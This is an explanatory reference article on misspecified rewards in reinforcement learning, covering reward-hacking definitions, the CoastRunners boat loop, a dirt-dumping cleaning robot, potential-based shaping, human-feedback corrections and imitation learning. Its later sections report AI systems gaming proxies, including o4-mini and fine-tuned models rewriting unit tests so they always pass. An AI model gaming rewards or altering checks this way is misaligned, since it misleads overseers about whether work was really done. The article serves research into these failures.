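# Why every remedy for a misspecified reward relies on some other correct specification

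## What is a misspecified reward, and what is claimed about its remedies?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The designers decide how that number depends on what happens, and they hope that a program that earns a high reward will also have done what they wanted. A reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from how the designers would. Engineers have several methods for limiting the damage without writing a better reward. The claim is that every such method relies on something else being right, such as an example to copy or a record of normal behaviour. Depending on how one reads it, the claim is either close to a truism or describes a serious obstacle.

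### Learning from a reward

The learning program is usually called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to another and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent loses one point at every step, so the shortest way out loses the fewest points. The designers express the goal only through the reward, and the agent has to discover that a short path earns the highest total.

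A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: for each state, an action, or a probability for each action available there. Learning consists of changing the policy. To compare two policies one needs a single number for a whole run of behaviour, and the standard choice is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small γ makes the agent favour immediate rewards. Because outcomes may depend on chance, the value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. A reward function therefore ranks all policies from worst to best, and most of what follows concerns that ranking.

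### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the function that scores behaviour as the designers intend. Usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the function they train the system on.

Designers have good reasons for using a proxy. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that matches the real aim exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that has never succeeded receives only zeros and learns nothing from them, so experts replace the sparse reward with a denser one, which they typically find by trial and error. For language models, the reason is different. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes human preferences as expensive to gather, noisy and hard to observe, so developers train on substitutes: scores learned from human ratings, labels from another AI system, or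 programs that check the answer. This report uses that paper's definition of misspecification, in which the proxy fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true reward.

Some failures of this kind are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drew the line between those and the dangerous ones. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

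J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ is the true reward, a change from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, which is what "reward hacking" means here.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is misspecified but not hackable, because no change of rooms raises the proxy total while lowering the true one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic at 1 and the bedroom and kitchen together at 0, though those two are truly worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can also be hackable, depending on their true values. It is not hackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth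 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, while the proxy still gives those two twice the reward.

The definition is strict, since one bad pair of policies anywhere in the set is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, even if training would never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes cases that worry nobody. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but no one expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the set contains every policy, including randomised ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent.

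*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. It fits ordinary usage better, since people tend to complain of hacking when the result is worse than what they had before. It also requires someone to pick the base policy, so even diagnosing reward hacking depends on a second thing that the designers treat as acceptable.

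### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers there trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

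The learning algorithm worked correctly here, finding a policy that earned a high proxy reward, which was the score. The true reward is less clear. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, suggest that it may be the boat's final position or the time it takes to finish, depending on what the designers had in mind. Staying in the lagoon does badly on both measures, but they would rank some races differently, and the designers had never needed to choose between them.

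Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, reduced the case to a small board. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a second score, which it never sees, measures its net progress clockwise around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns exactly as much as going round the track. They ask how the agent could know that this is not an equally valid way of earning reward. It could not tell from the points alone.

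Some current systems still fail on the small board. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of it without stating the goal. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The looping model earned fewer visible points than the lapping one, so looping was a poor policy even by the proxy, and this failure is weaker evidence than the original boat's.

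### A cleaning robot that can make its own work

A simpler, long-standing example is enough for testing remedies. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt on the floor and starts over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a similar example of an office robot that creates messes because it earns reward for cleaning them.

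In this example, a room holds one heap of dirt. The two states are dirt on the floor and dirt in the robot's bin. When the dirt is on the floor, the robot can collect it for a reward of 1. When the dirt is in the bin, the robot can dump it for a reward of 0. In either state, it can also wait for a reward of 0.

Start with the dirt on the floor and compare two policies. The tidy policy collects the dirt once and then waits for ever, so its return is 1. The looping policy collects, dumps, collects, dumps, and so on without end. It earns 1 on every second step, which gives

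1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²),

or about 5.26 at γ = 0.9. The loop beats the tidy policy at every discount factor above zero, and raising γ only widens the gap.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor. At γ = 0.9, the tidy policy has a true value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The loop leaves the floor clean only every other step, so its true value is 5.26. The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, so this pair of rewards is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

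The example assumes that the designers cannot write down the true reward, although anybody could for a room with two states, because it stands in for tasks where the true reward is unavailable. Cleaning a real floor is somewhat like this. Russell and Norvig remark in the same footnote that determining how clean a floor is takes more than weighing the dirt. So the robot's designers want a clean floor but have only a proxy that rewards pick-ups.

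### Remedies and their outside standards

A remedy here is any method for reducing the harm from a misspecified reward without first writing the true reward. Its outside standard is whatever the method assumes is correct without relying on the proxy reward.

In its post on the boat race, OpenAI suggested some early remedies. One was learning from demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. This uses the human player as the outside standard. Another was training on many similar games so that the agent could infer a common-sense reward for this one, which makes the other games the standard. OpenAI conceded that this second approach could go wrong. If most racing games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, an agent might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is a disaster.

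Four families of remedy recur in the literature.

| Remedy | What the designers do | What it takes as right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Add an extra term to the proxy reward | The extra term, for instance a score for each state of the room |
| Demonstrations | Have the system imitate someone who does the task, or infer a reward from what that person does | The demonstrator |
| Anomaly detection | Raise an alarm, or step in, when behaviour looks unusual | A picture of normal behaviour |
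| Limiting the optimiser | Restrict how hard the system pursues the proxy reward, often by keeping it near an existing policy | A trusted policy, meaning one that the designers assume behaves acceptably |

The right-hand column is a first pass, and the last row is the most open to dispute, since a designer might hope to weaken the pursuit of the proxy without trusting any particular policy. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which rewarded steps along the way and changed what the best policy was. On that reading, the boat went round in circles because shaping, one of the remedies in the table, was misapplied.

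### Three readings of the claim

"Every remedy relies on some other correct specification" can mean at least three things. The sorting that follows is this reference's own.

On the weak reading, every remedy uses information that the proxy reward lacks. Suppose a factory wants to wear-test the cleaning robot's suction motor. It might also give a reward of 1 per pick-up, and for its purposes the endless loop is exactly right. The household and the factory have the same proxy reward but opposite wishes, so nothing computed from the reward alone can suit them both. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty in some states: "Without additional information, the robot has no way of knowing what to do." Refuting the weak reading would require a method that works from the proxy alone, across all the wishes the proxy might stand for. Establishing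 it requires an argument or a proof. An experiment on a single robot could neither refute nor establish it.

The middle reading is stricter, requiring the added information to be right wherever optimisation leads, including situations the designers never considered. Ordinary proxies give a reason to doubt that it will be. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses tracks how well it cleans, until someone rewards the robot for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain. An outside standard may have the same weakness. For example, demonstrations of proper boat racing don't show what to do in a lagoon the racers never enter. But a remedy also changes where the system goes, and an agent that stays on the course doesn't need guidance about the lagoon. Researchers have to determine for each method whether the standard must be right everywhere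 or only in the region where the remedy keeps the system. They can use mathematical bounds where these are available, and otherwise experiments with strong optimisation.

On the strong reading, getting the outside standard right is as hard as writing the true reward, so the remedy makes the problem no easier. Many researchers work as if this is false. Skalse and colleagues think that writing broad human values into a reward may be intractable, and they name imitation learning among the more promising alternatives. That would make little sense if finding a good demonstrator were as hard as writing a good reward. Most people can clean a room even though few could define "clean", which is evidence against the strong reading for small household robots. This evidence is much weaker for tasks that no person can do well or judge whether someone else has done well.

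The strong reading is a comparison of difficulty, so it needs evidence about how hard the standard is to obtain, how often it is wrong, and whether its errors are easier to find than errors in the reward. A proof of the weak reading provides none of this evidence, because necessary information can still be easy to obtain. An experiment in which a remedy fails supports the middle reading for that remedy, but does not show how much work a better standard would have taken.

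## Can reward shaping repair a wrong reward?

Reward shaping adds an extra term to the reward during training, usually because the original reward is too sparse. An agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′ normally earns R(s, a, s′). With shaping it earns R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′), where the designers choose F. One form of F never changes which policy is best, whatever numbers the designers put into it. This form is therefore safe to add to a correct reward, but it cannot repair a misspecified one.

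### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned a reward and riding away from it cost nothing, and the agent kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent was riding towards the goal for part of each lap, so every lap earned it more reward.

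Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of states. Each move earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100, so a step forward and a step back total −2. If the designers add a bonus of 3 for each forward step, the same two steps total +1, and without discounting the agent can repeat them until it has earned more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the designers also subtract 3 for each backward step, the total returns to −2.

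The original aim, reaching the goal, was right throughout. The fault came in with the shaping term.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. The designers assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and set

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and each square's potential was the negative of the estimated number of moves left to the goal. The agent gained a small reward for each move closer to the goal and lost the same amount for each move away.

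The proof needs only addition. Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later potential except the last. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to nothing as the run goes on, which leaves

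shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount of return, even after averaging over chance events. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies by return, bad ones as well as optimal ones.

The leftover term matters in the many tasks that stop after a fixed time or on reaching a goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state with potential 0 are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first whenever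 γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Some researchers deliberately leave the potential in place. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

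The condition also applies to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly train these models with γ = 1 and a single reward at the end of each response, and use shaping to provide more frequent signals. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. A potential that scores unfinished drafts preserves the ranking of responses only if it drops to zero when the response is complete. Otherwise, the leftover term is added to the reward for the finished text, and the model will learn to increase that term too.

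The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates in full. If F does not have the potential-based form, then for some environment and original reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. For example, suppose F gives a larger total bonus along one route between two states than along another. In an environment where the original reward slightly favours the route with the smaller bonus, shaping would reverse the choice.

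This claim covers only some environments, and Ng and colleagues qualify it with "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A bonus that is not potential-based may be harmless in the environment where the designers use it. But if they want to change which policy is best, they have to use such a bonus.

### The wrong optimum survives too

The proof holds whether or not R is right. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical setting as one in which the original objective remains the standard for judging the result. If R is a proxy that ranks a bad policy first, the shaped reward ranks the same policy first. Any pair of policies that made the proxy hackable before shaping still makes it hackable afterwards, because shaping subtracts the same constant from both policies' returns.

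At γ = 0.9, the cleaning robot's proxy return is 1 if it collects the dirt once and 1/0.19, or 5.26, if it collects and dumps the dirt forever. Suppose the designers try to express their preference for a clean floor by giving the clean state a potential of 10 and the dirty state a potential of 0.

The robot now receives 10 for collecting (1 + 0.9 × 10) and −10 for dumping. It receives −1 for waiting on a clean floor, because the potential it keeps is discounted by one step (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1). The next table compares this change with a plain penalty of 1 for dumping.

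| | Proxy reward alone | Potential of 10 on the clean floor | Penalty of 1 for dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dump | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Wait on a clean floor | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Return from collecting once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return from looping | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0.53 |

With the potential added, the tidy robot receives 10 at first and then loses 1 at every later step. Those losses total 9 after discounting, which leaves 1. The looping robot receives 10 − 9 + 8.1 − 7.29 + ... = 10/1.9 ≈ 5.26. The penalty for dumping is now ten times the original reward for collecting, but the loop's total return is the same as before because the robot recovers the penalty with its next collection.

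A well-chosen potential speeds up learning, which is harmful here because the robot learns the wrong behaviour faster. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy when the potential of each state equals the best return available from it. For this robot, the best return is 5.26 from a dirty floor and 4.74 from a clean one, because from a clean floor the next collection is one step further away. The most helpful potential is therefore higher for the dirty floor. With it, the shaped reward is 0 for both collecting and dumping and −0.47 for waiting on a clean floor, so even the immediate rewards favour the loop of collecting and dumping.

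The penalty in the last column works because it is not potential-based. If the penalty for dumping is p, the loop is worth

(1 − 0.9p)/0.19,

and this falls below 1 only when p is greater than 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves the loop worth 2.89. The threshold equals γ, for a simple reason: a robot standing on a clean floor can pay p now to earn 1 a step later, and that reward is worth γ today.

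To choose this penalty, the designers had to know that dumping was the fault and how much reward the proxy gave for collecting what was dumped. They did not need to fully define a clean room, which is some evidence against the strong reading of the claim, that the outside standard is as hard to get right as the reward. The penalty also applies only to dumping, so if the robot learns to tip over a plant pot and collect the soil, it gets the same reward it used to get from dumping and collecting.

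Designers could also break Grześ's rule deliberately. If the cleaning robot's run ends after four steps and the potential of 10 is left in place, finishing with a clean floor adds 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 to the return. Collecting once and waiting is then worth 7.56, but collecting, dumping, collecting again and waiting is worth 8.37. The plan with the highest return therefore includes one needless mess, which the robot cleans up before the run ends. The leftover term changes what the robot is rewarded for, but only in the final state.

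### What changes when training stops early

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies, but a potential can still affect which policy an agent finds in the time available. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for a class of learning algorithms that keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the return that follows each action in each state. An agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts from Q-values set by the potential. The potential is in effect a first guess at the Q-values, and a bad guess slows learning while a good one speeds it up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the benefit depends on how well the potential's scale and offset suit the starting Q-values and the rewards, even though neither affects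 the ranking of policies.

So a potential of 10 on the clean floor might keep an undertrained cleaning robot tidy, because waiting has a higher immediate reward (−1) than dumping (−10). This advantage disappears once the robot learns to connect dumping with the collection that follows. Over two steps, dumping and then collecting totals −10 + 9 = −1, while waiting twice totals −1.9.

This reply is right about how training works, but it doesn't help the designers much. They would have to stop training while the robot was still too short-sighted to find the loop, and they couldn't use the proxy to choose that moment, because the robot's proxy score rises when it starts looping. They would need some other way of recognising a good policy. And the potential had this temporary effect only because they had built into it their own judgement that a clean floor is better than a dirty one.

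### Penalising a known fault

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combines both kinds of shaping in a task much like the cleaning robot's. The environment is a five-by-five grid with four heaps of dirt and one disposal bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one heap at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, so a cell covered by a rug scores the same as a clean one. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

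Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that always hid the dirt and one that always delivered it. They finished with almost the same proxy scores, 24.0 and 23.9, but the true reward averaged 0 for hiding and 3.6 for delivering.

Next, Osei trained an agent on one fixed layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward was the change in the proxy plus a potential-based term, which used the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the agent was carrying dirt, to the bin. The trained agent reached a proxy score of 23 and used the rug twice, but delivered no dirt. Osei had added the potential because an agent exploring at random rarely found any way to earn reward, with or without delivering dirt. The shaping may well have helped the agent find a way that involved no delivery, but Osei did not train an agent without shaping to confirm this.

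The correction was a penalty of 1 for each use of the rug and another 1 if the episode ended with the agent still carrying dirt. Training subtracted twice this penalty from the reward. After 800 episodes, the agent again reached a proxy score of 23, but it delivered two of the four heaps and never used the rug.

Osei also proved an identity for this environment. Over any episode,

total rise in proxy = total true reward + total cost.

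Each heap that disappears from the sensor is under a rug, in the bin or in the agent's hands at the end of the episode, and the penalty covers exactly the two bad outcomes. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward during training, but by the identity, the proxy minus the penalty equals the true reward for the episode. The designer had listed every way to cheat and set the correct penalty for each, which is a complete specification of the task in another form. This was possible because the grid allows only two ways to cheat. Osei does not expect the identity to hold automatically in environments where one action can both help and harm the objective.

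The repair also relied on a second outside standard, 20 episodes of honest behaviour that Osei recorded before training. Half of every training batch came from these recordings. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote them with the agent's own experience, and true performance fell back towards that of the uncorrected agent despite the penalty. The penalty had made honest delivery earn more reward than cheating, but the agent was unlikely to discover by chance the whole sequence of finding, lifting, carrying and depositing dirt.

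Osei describes the final policy as free of both hiding and abandonment, but the reported totals are a proxy rise of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Since the agent never uses the rug, the remaining cost must be from a heap that it picked up and never delivered. The experiment also covers only one layout, so it doesn't show whether the correction works on others.

### Letting a user find the fault

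In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the need for designers to know the fault in advance. They argue that people often recognise unwanted behaviour more easily than they can write a reward that rules it out. For example, someone who struggles to define good driving can easily see that a car is going too fast.

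The ITERS method alternates between training and feedback. After every 10,000 or 20,000 training steps, a user looks at the agent's ten highest-scoring runs, marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour, and explains each mark by pointing to a feature, an action or a rule. The program keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest, which turns each mark into 10,000 similar examples. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user would have marked a given stretch. When the agent resumes training, its reward is reduced by that prediction times a weight λ. This penalty depends on the agent's last several steps, so it is not the difference of a potential between two states, and it can change which policy is best.

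Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three rewards that each left something out. In a small grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward but nothing for turning, so it learned to spin on the spot. A highway driving task had no penalty for changing lanes, and a stock-keeping task left out the cost of deliveries. In the grid and stock-keeping tasks, agents trained with ITERS performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and on the highway ITERS brought lane changes down to the same level. ITERS used an average of 3 marks in the grid, 4.34 in stock-keeping and 123.33 on the highway, where the unwanted behaviour could take many more forms.

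As with the dumping penalty, the size of the correction mattered. The best weights (λ) were 0.1 in the grid, 0.5 in stock-keeping and 2 on the highway. Weights of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to fix the driving within 50 rounds. In the grid, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 slowed the correction, which Gajcin and colleagues attribute to heavy penalties discouraging good behaviour as well. They adjusted λ by hand and compared the results with an agent trained on the true reward, a comparison that a designer who needed ITERS could not make.

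A program, not a person, gave the feedback in these experiments. It marked every run that broke a fixed rule, such as a limit of five orders in a week. Whoever wrote that rule already knew what the reward had left out. The counts therefore show how few marks can be enough when the user recognises the fault every time, but not how reliably people recognise it. Gajcin and colleagues name a study with real users as future work.

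### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also write the shaping term. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and asked for a reward function in Python, which they used to train a separate agent. They did not require the function to be potential-based, and they do not claim that the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same.

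In one of their tasks, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid, with a reward only at the end. Without shaping, agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten training runs. With the model's first attempt at a shaping reward, the success rate rose to 58.3 percent, but results varied greatly between runs. One of the reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent went in circles to collect this reward, as the bicycle had 28 years earlier, and solved the task about 5 percent of the time.

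Wang, Tang and colleagues then let the model revise its function up to three times after short trial runs. Success rose to 97.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for a reward written by hand. On a task of crossing a gap in a field of lava, the model's rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4 percent without shaping to 38.2 percent with the first version and 54.4 percent after revision.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from diagnosing each fault. On the key-and-door task, revision with only the performance figures reached 68.6 percent, and adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised this to 87.6 percent. Wang, Tang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt had the same guidance as the revisions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

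The revisions depended on a measure of success that was already correct. The program warned the language model of possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. It could calculate the success rate because the grids record whether the agent reached the goal. The original reward was sparse but correct, so the method could use it to catch errors in the shaping. If the grids had rewarded the wrong goal, an agent that reached it would have passed the check.

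Even with a correct measure, the warning was unreliable. In a small test with three training runs per setting, removing it raised success on another grid task from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite functions that already worked. On simulated running and hopping robots, where no one had defined success as a yes-or-no outcome, the check systematically gave false alarms. For these robots, Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced it with a check on whether returns were rising, which removed one source of false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' movement.

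## Can demonstrations take the place of a reward?

Learning from demonstrations can drop the proxy reward altogether, whereas shaping keeps it and adds to it. Someone does the task, and the system either copies that person's actions or infers from them what the person wanted. A system that copies can't be relied on to do better than the demonstrator, and over a long task it may need the demonstrator's advice in situations that person would never have got into. A system that infers the aim could outperform the demonstrator, but behaviour alone does not determine what the aim was.

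### Copying the demonstrator

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into prediction. The designers record the states an expert meets and the action the expert takes in each, then train a policy to predict the action from the state. Let ℓ(s, π) be 1 if policy π chooses a different action from the expert in state s, and 0 if it chooses the same one. Training looks for the policy that minimises

the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states s that the expert visits.

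This objective contains no reward. If someone shows the cleaning robot how to collect the heap of dirt and then wait, a robot that copies the demonstrator perfectly never dumps the dirt, however much doing so would increase the proxy reward.

Developers of language models use the same method, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in a demonstrated answer. The usual measure of error is the logarithmic loss, −log π(token | text so far), which is zero when the model gives the demonstrator's token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

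### Why small errors compound

The training average covers the expert's states, but a clone that acts for itself meets the states its own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then compound, and that the guarantee on performance weakens with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states. Then

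clone's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to err, since the error probabilities over a whole run add up to Tε. The other comes from the damage one error can do. In the worst case, all the error probability falls on the first step, so with probability Tε the clone errs there, enters states for which it has no training data, and incurs the maximum loss at all T steps.

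If the clone errs in one of every 10,000 of the expert's states, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 on a task of 100 steps and 100 on a task of 1,000 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, because on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

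### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the program trains a clone on the recording. The clone then performs the task, and the expert says what he or she would have done in each state it reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the clone that does best on a validation test.

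For a clone with error rate ε in the states it visits itself, the guarantee becomes

clone's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 5 and the same error rate as before, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 0.5. But if one wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than plain cloning's.

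Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on tasks including a kart-racing game with a human expert, and it outperformed earlier methods. In such a test, the expert has to say how to steer from positions that a good driver never gets into. DAgger collects the expert's advice for the states the clone itself reaches, so it works only if the advice is still good there. This matches the middle reading of the claim about remedies, that the outside standard must be right wherever the system goes.

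*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakens the case for continuing to ask the expert. It analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss by comparing whole runs of the clone with whole runs of the expert, whereas the older argument compared them step by step. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the candidate policies form a finite set Π, each applying one rule at every step. With n demonstrations, the clone's shortfall is then at most of order T·log|Π|/n, which grows in proportion to the number of steps T. If the total reward for a run has a fixed limit, the bound does not depend on T. Without further assumptions about Π, no method that keeps asking the expert can improve on this.

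Both results can be true because Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given and asked how much harm it could do, while Foster and colleagues asked how small the harm becomes after n demonstrations. Their theorem assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the expert's own policy. If the expert acts partly at random, harm that grows with the square of T can still be unavoidable. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clone worse relative to the expert. Foster and colleagues still think that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings and that asking the expert again probably helps there, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to explain.

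All these guarantees compare the clone with the expert, and Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad. If the person demonstrating to the cleaning robot sweeps the dirt under a rug, a robot that does the same meets every bound.

### When the expert is another language model

On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger for language models. A student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each step, and the student learns to match them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to DAgger and treats the teacher's reliability on the student's text as an open question.

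In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the first part of a student's solution to a competition mathematics problem and asked it to finish the solution. They repeated this for two teachers on five sets of problems.

| Share of the student's answer already written | Accuracy of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 46.63% |
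| Half | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| Nine tenths | 22.36% | 36.51% |

The first teacher loses more than half its accuracy when it must continue from the middle of a student's answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the teachers on their own half-finished answers, so the drop may come partly from the length of the text or the difficulty of resuming. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence on the cause. The longer a teacher's starting text follows a student's incorrect answer, the less often the teacher reaches the right result, and this decline differs clearly from what happens with correct answers. The paper proposes using the teacher's advice on the whole of a correct answer but only on the opening of an incorrect one.

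Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the teacher by giving it unfinished student answers and rewarding it for reaching the correct final answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy when continuing from the halfway point rose to 49.88 percent, although its accuracy on fresh problems fell by 6.6 points. A student that learned from the retrained teacher scored 35.30 percent, compared with 31.52 percent for one that learned from the original. Both approaches require knowing whether an answer is correct. That is easy in mathematics with known answers, but it means the demonstrator now depends on a correct reward, which demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

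### What bad demonstrations do

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few demonstrations contain cheating. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

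The demonstrations came from o4-mini, a stronger model. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept every demonstration that passed the test. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2 percent, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter could not remove them because it used the proxy reward.

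They then trained models on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the demonstrations, but with them, models that had not cheated before began to do so within about 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96.3 percent of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85 percent when it sampled at random. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

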